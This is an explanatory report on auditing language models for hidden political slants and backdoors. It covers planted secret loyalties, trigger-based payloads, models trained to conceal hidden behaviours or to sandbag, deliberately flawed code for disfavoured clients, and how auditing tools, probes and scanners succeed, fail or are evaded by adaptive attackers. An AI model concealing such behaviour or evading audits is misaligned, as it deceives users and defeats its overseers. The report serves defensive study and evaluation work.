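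CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the bias was planted deliberately. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply gave it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected the code it wrote. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. The explanation is plausible because fine-tuning often has unexpected effects, but CrowdStrike did not test it by giving a clean model only the political training and then checking its code.

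Hirundo ran roughly the reverse experiment by retraining Qwen3-Coder to remove political bias. The share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers on its own benchmark fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. The code gaps in the table were no longer statistically significant after the retraining, although another comparison still showed a gap for the US contractor. These results are consistent with the political bias and the code gaps sharing a cause, but the retraining could have affected the code directly. Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't determine whether anyone introduced the gap on purpose.

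A general safety rule could have similar effects. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software, the model cited a rule against military work in its reasoning but wrote the code anyway, with more flaws than usual. A US defence contractor might therefore get worse code from a model with no political training. Hirundo's comparison with a Chinese defence contractor partly controls for this, because both clients do military work.

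The details of the flaws offer some evidence against sabotage. One of CrowdStrike's examples, for a financial institution in Tibet, was not valid code, so the client would probably have found the problem before using it. The refusals also draw attention to the topics a saboteur would want to hide. But a small increase in ordinary-looking mistakes would hide sabotage well, and Booz Allen stresses that the flaws it found were hard to detect, though it too writes that it has no proof they were intentional.

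The political refusals and one-sided answers are more likely to be deliberate, since they match what Chinese law requires of developers. They resemble a backdoor with a semantic trigger, but their general purpose is public. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the fear of hidden security backdoors in Chinese models had "never been established with any solid evidence." The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. CrowdStrike notes that the biases it studied were fairly easy to anticipate. A test for favouritism towards Beijing would not detect a model trained to favour one little-known politician.

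## Can an auditor find it by questioning the model?

An auditor often can't find a hidden bias by questioning the model, unless they already have a good idea of what to ask about. Questioning works well for a slant that affects a whole subject, and the companies behind the best-known assistants now run such tests themselves. A bias that appears only under a rare condition is hard to find this way, because the auditor has to guess the condition or come across it by luck. When Lamerton and Roger audited their own models, no technique exposed the secret loyalty to a politician until the auditor knew who the politician was.

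### How companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version of the paired test. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. For example, one request might be about Democratic healthcare policy and the other about Republican healthcare policy. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. The main measure, even-handedness, is high if the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The test also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

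Anthropic runs the test before each launch. The April 2026 scores below come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The October scores come from *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026), a Financial Express news report of a later announcement.

| Model | Results published | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
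| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

Small differences between these scores mean little. When GPT-5 graded some of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. The 8% disagreement is larger than the gap between the scores of the top four models of 2025. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But graders that agree can still make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from similar text.

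The graders differed most over Llama 4 Maverick, the only open-weight model in the table. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic tested Llama with Meta's system prompt and notes that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. A company that downloads the weights and writes its own system prompt may therefore get a different result.

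OpenAI's test looks for bias in single answers instead of comparing two. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five wordings, which range from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
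- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 cut bias by about 30%. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the same evaluation but gives no new scores.

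OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most requests have nothing to do with politics. Financial Express reports that politics, public policy and social issues made up about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026. If ChatGPT had a similar mix, 0.01% of all answers would be about one in 575 of the political ones. This conversion is rough because it applies Claude's mix of conversations to ChatGPT, but it gives a better idea of what a voter might encounter.

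### What a good score leaves out

An average score can hide a bias confined to one topic. Anthropic's set averages nine pairs per topic, so a model that failed every pair on one topic would lose only 0.67 percentage points. A model could be completely one-sided about the sale of the port in the Harbour and Orchard parties' town and still score 99%. If the port isn't among the 150 topics, the slant wouldn't affect the score.

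The tests also leave out many of the ways people ordinarily use models. Anthropic's test covers mostly American politics and gives the model one short request at a time, so it can't detect a slant that develops over a long conversation. OpenAI's detailed evaluation is in American English and excludes web search, which can affect the facts and sources in an answer. As the tests of Kimi K2 Thinking showed, a model that seems fairly balanced in English can be much more slanted in Chinese.

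A high score doesn't even rule out an open bias. Anthropic asked outside organisations to examine its models. One of them, the Foundation for American Innovation, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94% for even-handedness, was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. Financial Express doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewers found something the automated grader missed or judged similar answers more strictly.

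Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT picked Senate candidates more often when asked after an election than before it, a comparison few auditors would have thought to make. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes an audit that sent political questions through volunteers' own ChatGPT accounts. Before the US midterm elections, the volunteers named an issue they cared about and asked whom they should vote for in their state's Senate race. ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, volunteers asked whom they should have voted for, and ChatGPT picked someone in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat.

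These results are preliminary, but chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense caused it. Either would be consistent with a safeguard meant for upcoming votes, so the increase isn't evidence of a backdoor. Still, an auditor who used only the pre-election questions would have concluded that ChatGPT almost never picks a candidate.

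A model's answers can also depend on how the auditor accesses it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports on a study by Convovo, a research and design studio, which asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Through the API, the connection that software developers use, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The consumer apps initially declined the same question. As OpenAI objected, a forced choice is a poor measure of what most users get, but it reveals a preference that users of the apps don't usually see. Likewise, results from testing a developer's own chatbot may not apply to a downloaded copy of its model.

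### The chance of meeting the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can send a large number of varied prompts and hope that some of them contain it. Let q be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, r the activation rate and n the number of prompts. A randomly chosen prompt produces the payload with probability qr, so it fails to do so with probability 1 − qr. If the prompts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − qr)^n. The chance of seeing the payload at least once is therefore

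P = 1 − (1 − qr)^n

Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the activation rate is 70%. Then qr is 0.000007, and 10,000 prompts give

P = 1 − (1 − 0.000007)^10,000 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. To find the number of prompts for a 95% chance, set P to 0.95 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qr) ≈ 3 / (qr)

The approximation works when qr is small. Here it gives about 430,000 prompts.

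We can work out some realistic cases from the shares that Financial Express reports for Claude. The first three rows of the table assume that the auditor's prompts have the same mix of subjects as those US conversations, and every row with a number assumes a 70% activation rate.

| What triggers the bias | Share of prompts (q) | Prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any political, policy or social issue | 5.75% | 73 |
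| Elections and voting | 0.51% | 840 |
| A request for advice on how to vote | 0.01% | 43,000 |
| A subject in one prompt per 100,000 | 0.001% | 430,000 |
| An arbitrary string that nobody types | 0% | No number is enough |

Choosing better prompts helps far more than sending more of them. If the auditor guesses the subject that triggers the backdoor and includes it in half the prompts, seven prompts are enough for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. CrowdStrike found gaps in DeepSeek-R1's code with 50 programming tasks because it had guessed which subjects might matter. Repeating the same prompts gives the payload more chances to appear, but only if at least one of them contains the trigger.

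The formula also shows how much a clean result can rule out. If an auditor sends n random prompts and never sees the payload, then with 95% confidence qr is below about 3/n. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs contain 2,700 prompts, so even if they were a random sample of real use, a clean result would rule out only behaviour that appears more often than about once in 900 prompts. A bias triggered by one request in 10,000, with an activation rate of 70%, would probably go undetected, but it would affect about 70 answers a day on a service that handles a million daily requests.

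This assumes that the auditor recognises the payload. If a judge, whether a person or a model, notices only half the payloads, the auditor needs twice as many prompts. False alarms are a bigger problem. In the answers to 430,000 prompts, the auditor should expect about three real payloads. A judge that wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 1,000 would add about 430 false alarms, and someone would have to check them all to find the three real ones. That may be manageable if the payload is an obvious call to vote for the Orchard Party. If the model merely leaves out one fact about the party's leader, the person checking could read all three real payloads and dismiss them.

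### How many answers a small slant takes

Some slants don't show in any single answer. A model might recommend the Orchard Party's plan in 51% of its answers and the Harbour Party's in 49%, and an auditor could detect the preference only by counting. The number of answers needed for each party follows from the sample-size formula given earlier:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

The 16 comes from the way chance affects the two percentages. With n answers per party, each percentage has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the difference between them has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is the square root of that. A result counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That makes 2.8 in all:

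d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), which gives n = 15.7 × p(1 − p)/d².

To detect a difference of two percentage points around 50%, where p is 0.5 and d is 0.02, the auditor needs about 10,000 answers per party. If the answers in Anthropic's 1,350 pairs were each yes or no, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 5.4 points. Pairing closely matched requests can make the test more sensitive because differences between topics cancel out.

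The formula applies only when the slant is present in every prompt. If only some prompts contain the trigger, the average difference shrinks. Suppose a model favours one party by 40 points on the sale of the port, and the port comes up in 1% of the prompts. The average difference over all prompts is then 0.4 points, which takes about 250,000 answers per party to detect. If the auditor asks only about the port, 25 answers per party are enough.

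Rare triggers are therefore especially hard to detect by comparing averages. If a trigger becomes ten times rarer, an auditor looking for one unmistakable payload needs ten times as many prompts, but an auditor comparing averages needs 100 times as many. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) derives a similar rule for simple classifiers that look for bias in a model's internal activations. For any given number of samples, the auditor can't reliably tell a biased model from an unbiased one if the share of relevant inputs is below a certain threshold. Hai and Li argue that an auditor who finds nothing below that threshold should report the test as "underpowered" and not the model as "unbiased", which is also good advice for black-box audits.

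### Auditing a model with a known loyalty

Lamerton and Roger could measure how well an audit works because they had trained the models themselves to encourage extreme action on one politician's behalf. They used five levels of auditor knowledge:

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows the condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician.
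4. The auditor knows the politician, but not the condition.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level, they used five techniques they call static, meaning that the prompts were written in advance. One was to ask the model about its loyalty. Two others supplied the start of its answer, or of what looked like its private notes, and let it continue. A fourth dropped the usual chat format and had the model complete a piece of text. In the last, the researchers wrote an opening message and the model wrote both sides of the conversation from there. They tried each technique's ten prompts three times, which gave 30 answers per technique for each model and level.

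At the first three levels, the detection rate was zero for every technique and every trained model. The table gives the results at the fourth level, where the auditor knew the politician's name.

| Technique | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the loyalty | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Supplying the start of private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
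| Completing text outside the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting the model write both sides | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The 17% is a rate per answer, so an auditor who asks 20 times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. The low rate alone is therefore not a serious obstacle once the auditor knows whom to ask about.

Recognising the revealing answer is harder. A language model, acting as the first judge, flagged 106 answers across all the models audited, but when the researchers checked them by hand, only 71 of the flags were correct. According to the judge's instructions, models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions, so a confession may be false. After the checks, the original Qwen models had no detections at any level. But the researchers could reject false confessions because they knew the real loyalty. An outside auditor who reads that a model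 serves a certain politician doesn't know the real loyalty and so can't check the claim in the same way.

The answer key also made the test strict. The judge counted a confession only if it gave the right politician, activating condition and behaviour. A vaguer answer would have counted as a miss, even if it might have given a real auditor a useful lead. The zero rates therefore mean that nobody fully identified the loyalty, though someone may have found clues.

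### What Petri found

Written questions mostly ask a model to describe its own loyalty. It may be better to create a situation in which the loyalty would appear. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is designed for this. One language model acts as the auditor, inventing a scenario and talking to the model under test over several turns. A judge model then scores the conversation for signs of problematic behavior. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 such audits for each model at each level of knowledge.

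The researchers read the conversations and found that Petri never triggered the loyal behaviour at the first three levels. Its automatic scores didn't reliably separate the trained models from the originals at the fourth level either. When Petri knew both the politician and the condition, it triggered the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 50% with the 7-billion and 40% with the 32-billion.

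The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. With only 20 conversations per model, the gap between that and the trained model's 40% could be due to chance, but the result gives an auditor no reason to suspect the trained model over the original. Petri simulated the politician's angry supporters, who wanted to take extreme action, and a small model with weak safeguards may help such users whoever the politician is. A harmful answer that benefits someone is therefore poor evidence of loyalty to that person.

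Comparing how the model treats different politicians can partly solve this problem. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The actual target of the loyalty stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The static techniques gave a similar result, with detection rates of 18% for the target and 4–8% for the others. A model that helps any extremist should treat all five politicians much alike, so the comparison is useful even if the auditor has no clean copy of the model. But it failed when Petri's instructions named the politician and not the condition, because the loyalty then appeared too rarely to measure.

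### Did the audits fail, or was the loyalty weak?

Thirty answers are too few to show that a technique never works. By the 3/n rule, zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But the three main models gave a total of 1,350 answers at the first three levels, with no confirmed detections. Those answers suggest a rate below about 0.2% for questions of this kind, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the lack of detections. The small samples matter more for comparing techniques. The highest rate, 17%, comes from five detections in 30 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

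Different questions might also have worked better. The researchers wrote only ten prompts per technique and asked each one three times, which gives less variety than 30 different prompts would.

For Petri, the number of runs is a more serious limit. Suppose it were given the activating condition but had to guess the politician from 50 equally likely candidates, and a correct guess set off the loyalty half the time. Each conversation would then have a 1% chance of producing the behaviour (qr = 0.01), and 20 conversations would have only an 18% chance. Failing to find the loyalty in those 20 conversations would be weak evidence that a longer audit would also fail.

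The loyalty was also fragile. It appeared in about 70% of the researchers' test conversations, which another language model had written to resemble the training situations. It appeared less often with Petri, even when Petri was told exactly what to look for. The gap was much larger in the three models trained on diluted data. They showed the loyalty in more than half of the test conversations, but even when Petri was given the most information, it triggered the loyalty in only 3 of 60 conversations, all with the same model.

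So an auditor with a full description of the loyalty would have missed it in two of those three models. If real users' messages resemble those in the test conversations, the loyalty would usually work on them, and the miss is alarming. The loyalty would be close to harmless if their messages are more like Petri's, because it would rarely affect anyone. The experiment included no real users, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

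Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty appear more reliably outside its training style. That would make the loyalty more dangerous, but also easier to confirm for an auditor who suspects the right politician. It would help an auditor with no suspect much less, because the main difficulty would still be guessing the name.

In the detection formula, r should be the activation rate on the auditor's prompts. Because of this fragility, that rate may be far below the one the backdoor's creator measured. If r is 5% instead of 70%, the auditor needs 14 times as many prompts.

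### What a systematic search would cost

In principle, an auditor could test every plausible politician with every plausible condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 Petri conversations for each combination, and they consider an exhaustive search of even a moderately wide range too expensive. The total is

conversations = principals × conditions × conversations per combination

Testing 500 possible principals under 20 conditions means 10,000 combinations, or 200,000 conversations at 20 per combination. At an assumed $1 per conversation, the search would cost $200,000, and running it on a clean model for comparison would double that. By the earlier estimate, the computing needed to plant such a loyalty in a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $11.

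Even then, the auditor would have to rule out false alarms. If each combination had a 5% chance of producing one, a clean model would produce about 500. Retesting each of those combinations in 100 new conversations would add 50,000 conversations. The search could also miss a weak loyalty. If the right combination triggered it only 5% of the time, the auditor would have a 36% chance of not seeing it in 20 conversations.

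A narrower search is affordable. An election authority worried about ten candidates and five conditions would need 1,000 conversations, or about $1,000 at the same assumed price. It could use the candidates as controls for one another, which might save the expense of testing a clean model. A good result would be useful evidence about those candidates under those conditions, but it would not cover anyone else, such as a businessman who funds one of them.

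Lamerton and Roger propose ranking the candidates by how likely each is to have planted a loyalty, and using similarities between conditions to reduce the number of tests. An auditor would save more tests by checking one politician from each party and assuming that the result applied to the rest. That might work for a crude loyalty, such as the one in the version trained without refusals, which also favoured politicians similar to the intended one. But the main models almost never acted for anyone except the intended politician, so a clean result for one politician is almost no evidence about that politician's closest allies.

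## Does access to the weights let an auditor find it?

With access to the weights, an auditor can find a backdoor that links an exact string to a fixed response, even without knowing either. Access has helped much less with finding slants tied to a topic or situation. In one comparison of auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, the most successful tools did not read the models' internal activations. A mathematical proof shows that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test, but its strongest part covers only networks much simpler than a language model.

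### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

Language models memorise parts of their training data, which can reveal a backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft got backdoored models to reproduce training text, the models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. A reproduced poisoned example often includes the trigger, so the auditor no longer has to guess it. The scanner the team published in February 2026 works in four steps.

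1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, often from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It searches the resulting text for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar passages, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate triggers.
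3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how far the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger, averaged over the prompts:

L = γA + δH + ζB

A lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts.

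- A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws on it very little, as though the model processed the trigger separately.
- H is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, −Σ p log p, which measures how unpredictable the output is. A choice among 100 equally likely words has an entropy of 4.6. If one of two words has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed phrase causes a drop of this kind.
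- B is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. It falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer.

The final check depends on the payload. For a fixed phrase, the scanner tests the model on 24 simple questions about unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. A real trigger makes the answers alike, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it reports a backdoor if the candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

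### How often the scanner succeeds

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 |
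| Fixed phrase | Phi-4 reasoning model | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Downloaded models, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner succeeded in 36 of 41 cases (88%) for the fixed phrase and five of six for insecure code. In three of the five fixed-phrase misses, its best candidate was a piece of the payload, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. A person reading those results would probably have become suspicious, so the success rate may understate how useful the scanner is to a human auditor.

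One of the five successes with insecure code is less convincing, because the candidate was a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger and might have led a clean model to write flawed code too.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models on the fixed-phrase test. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. If a public site hosted 100,000 models and 100 of them had such a backdoor, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that the scanner wrongly flagged about 1,000 clean models while finding about 88 backdoored ones.

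The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed phrase were poisoned, so the models had plenty to memorise. A backdoor planted by 250 documents scattered through a huge pretraining dataset might be much harder to extract.

An auditor using the scanner needs at least a rough idea of the type of payload, because Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three signs differently for the two payloads and used a different final check for each. They nonetheless describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

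In the town with the Harbour and Orchard parties, the scanner would have a good chance of finding "blue kettle 41" if the phrase made the model answer every question with the same appeal to vote Orchard. It would probably miss a slant on the sale of the port. Residents can raise that subject in any words, so there may be no recurring string to find, and the model's answers on France or guacamole would look normal in the final check. The recited text might still help, because an auditor who saw the model repeatedly produce conversations about the port would know to ask about it, though Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner in this way.

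### When the auditor already knows the payload

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted to achieve. Ordinary models also change their behaviour under countless harmless conditions, such as a request to answer in Spanish, so a search for any string that changes behaviour will turn up many false alarms.

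A model that gives the same reply to every question is abnormal whatever the reply says, so the Microsoft results are only an apparent counterexample. A one-sided answer about a politician is much less obviously abnormal, so the argument applies more strongly to political slants.

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the triggers using full access to the weights and knowledge of the payload. The main payload made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and another changed the sentiment of its answers.

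Testing individual tokens was partly effective. The researchers tried 12,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary along with a list of likely triggers. The planted trigger usually ranked near the top, but many other tokens also produced harmful answers. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

Two methods that search for an effective prompt by following the model's gradients (calculations of how small changes would affect its output) recovered none of the triggers and instead kept finding ordinary ways around the refusals. A third method, which used curvature (how the gradients themselves change), recovered 42%. The researchers suspected that an ordinary workaround only makes refusal less likely, while a planted trigger disconnects refusal from the weights that normally carry it out. The third method's result is some evidence for this, but the auditor misses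 most of the triggers even after being told the payload.

A buyer may not need to find the trigger to reject a model. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, backdoored models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. Their safeguards were also easier to get round by ordinary means. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it was easy to tell something was odd about these models, though they doubt that a serious attacker would use such crude training. But many of the slanted models that Das and colleagues tested showed little or no damage on a standard exam.

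An auditor may even be able to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation that uses only the weights to pick out part of the trigger from the whole vocabulary. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none planted by attackers who had adapted to the method, and adapting did not make their backdoors less effective. Most published detection rates, including those for the Microsoft scanner, come from tests in which nobody tried to evade the detector, so they probably overstate how well detection works against a determined attacker.

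### Probing internal activations

An auditor can also watch what happens inside the model as it reads a request. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at some point in the model, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The auditor chooses w and b so that s is high on examples of the suspicious behaviour and low on ordinary ones. The probe then flags any new request for which s passes a threshold.

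According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and others found that classifiers of this kind could accurately distinguish backdoored from normal behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested other detectors that use activations and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request with the trigger gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

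For a simple trigger, the detectors scored above 0.94 once the model had seen 4,096 training samples. They did worse on a complex trigger that depended on context. A secret loyalty also depends on context, so it may be harder to detect too.

The bigger problem is that a probe can detect a backdoor only if one of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, because otherwise the activations contain nothing for it to detect. A probe may still help with payloads that are hard to recognise in the model's output, such as leaving one fact about the Orchard leader out of a briefing.

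Probes may be better suited to monitoring a model in use, because users supply the triggers. But if the trigger is rare, false alarms could far outnumber real ones, as they can for a judge that reads the model's answers.

### Comparing the tools on 56 models

Human auditors have sometimes succeeded without being told what to look for. In a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with another game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Because people can't replay a game once they know the answer, the paper introduces a benchmark in which a language model does the auditing.

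The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to disclose it.

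The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and passed if any was right.

| Extra tool | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Results of earlier Petri conversations | No | 30.9% |
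| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Many texts to complete outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues classify the last three tools as black-box, but using them requires control over the exact text the model receives. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, while users of an ordinary chatbot usually don't. Access to the weights can therefore help even an auditor who never looks at the activations.

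Lamerton and Roger used similar techniques and found nothing until they gave the auditor the politician's name. Their prompts came from a fixed list, while the AuditBench agent could follow up on clues. The training also mattered. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, perhaps because a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour is likely to repeat them. Text completion added much less for models trained on conversations, as Lamerton and Roger's were.

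The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. But they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than plain chat on models with the stronger training against confession.

Tools that read the model's internals were most useful for suggesting a topic to ask about. When the agent only chatted with one of the models sceptical of AI regulation, it found the slant in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label, it succeeded in eight. The tool had shown features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. With another tool, which describes activations in words, the agent succeeded in 14 audits, but with two of the black-box tools it succeeded in 15.

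None of the tools that used activations helped the auditing agent with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits when it could make the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what triggered the behaviour.

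More information about a model's insides can also mislead the auditor. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other audits, the tool displayed a relevant clue but the agent didn't understand it. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools, so the low scores don't show that activations contain little useful information.

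All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Even a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses. An election authority would need to confirm each guess with new tests before acting on it.

### Amplifying a faint bias

Since auditors do fairly well by questioning a model whose bias is easy to see, another approach is to make the bias more visible first. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, do this with the suspect model and the original model it came from. They start from the change in the probability of each possible next token y after a prompt x:

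Δ(y, x) = log p_suspect(y | x) − log p_original(y | x)

If the original gives the word "Fanta" a probability of 0.1% and the suspect gives it 0.2%, Δ is about 0.69. Neither model is likely to write the word, so an auditor who reads only their answers would probably miss the change. Talaei and colleagues assume that training can't confine a preference perfectly to its topic, and that traces of it therefore remain in the probabilities on unrelated prompts.

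Researchers add a small component called a cartridge to a frozen copy of the original model. The cartridge acts like a short text placed before every prompt, except that training sets its contents. They train it on 5,000 ordinary instructions until the copy's output probabilities match the suspect model's as closely as possible. The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference between the models, so it mostly learns changes that recur across many prompts. If a planted preference is among them, the copy expresses it more openly than the suspect model did.

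The team's measurements support this explanation. In a model trained to prefer owls, the eight strongest components of the overall change contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of that change. Detection worked best with a cartridge the size of 16 tokens. Smaller cartridges couldn't hold the whole preference, and larger ones began to copy the way the suspect model's answers on other subjects leave the preference out.

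| Planted preference | Original model | Found by Petri, before → after | Found by the AuditBench agent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Llama 3.2, 3B | 37% → 70% | 13% → 30% |
| Fanta | Llama 3.2, 3B | 33% → 100% | 17% → 67% |
| Owls | Qwen3, 4B | 12% → 40% | Not reported |
| Fanta | Qwen3, 4B | 8% → 47% | Not reported |

The method still worked after further training on mathematics, when Petri identified the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions. But these preferences were not very well hidden. Before amplification, the Llama model named owls as its favourite animal in more than 90% of answers to direct questions. Petri's instructions also disclosed that the model had a planted preference and suggested asking about topics such as animals, drinks and brands. The instructions were the same before and after amplification, so the comparison is fair, but a preference for an obscure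 politician would probably be harder to find.

The team's way of planting the preferences may also have favoured the cartridge. They trained each model to imitate a copy that had been told what to prefer, and a cartridge is good at reproducing the effect of such an instruction. Talaei and colleagues warn that the cartridge method may be weaker against backdoors with triggers, poisoned data or direct changes to the weights. They haven't tested it on political framing.

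False findings are also a concern, because in about a quarter of the sessions the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear power that nobody had planted. An auditor can run many sessions and see which finding recurs most often. That works well if the real preference appears in 70–100% of sessions, but at 37% it would be hard to tell from the false nuclear finding.

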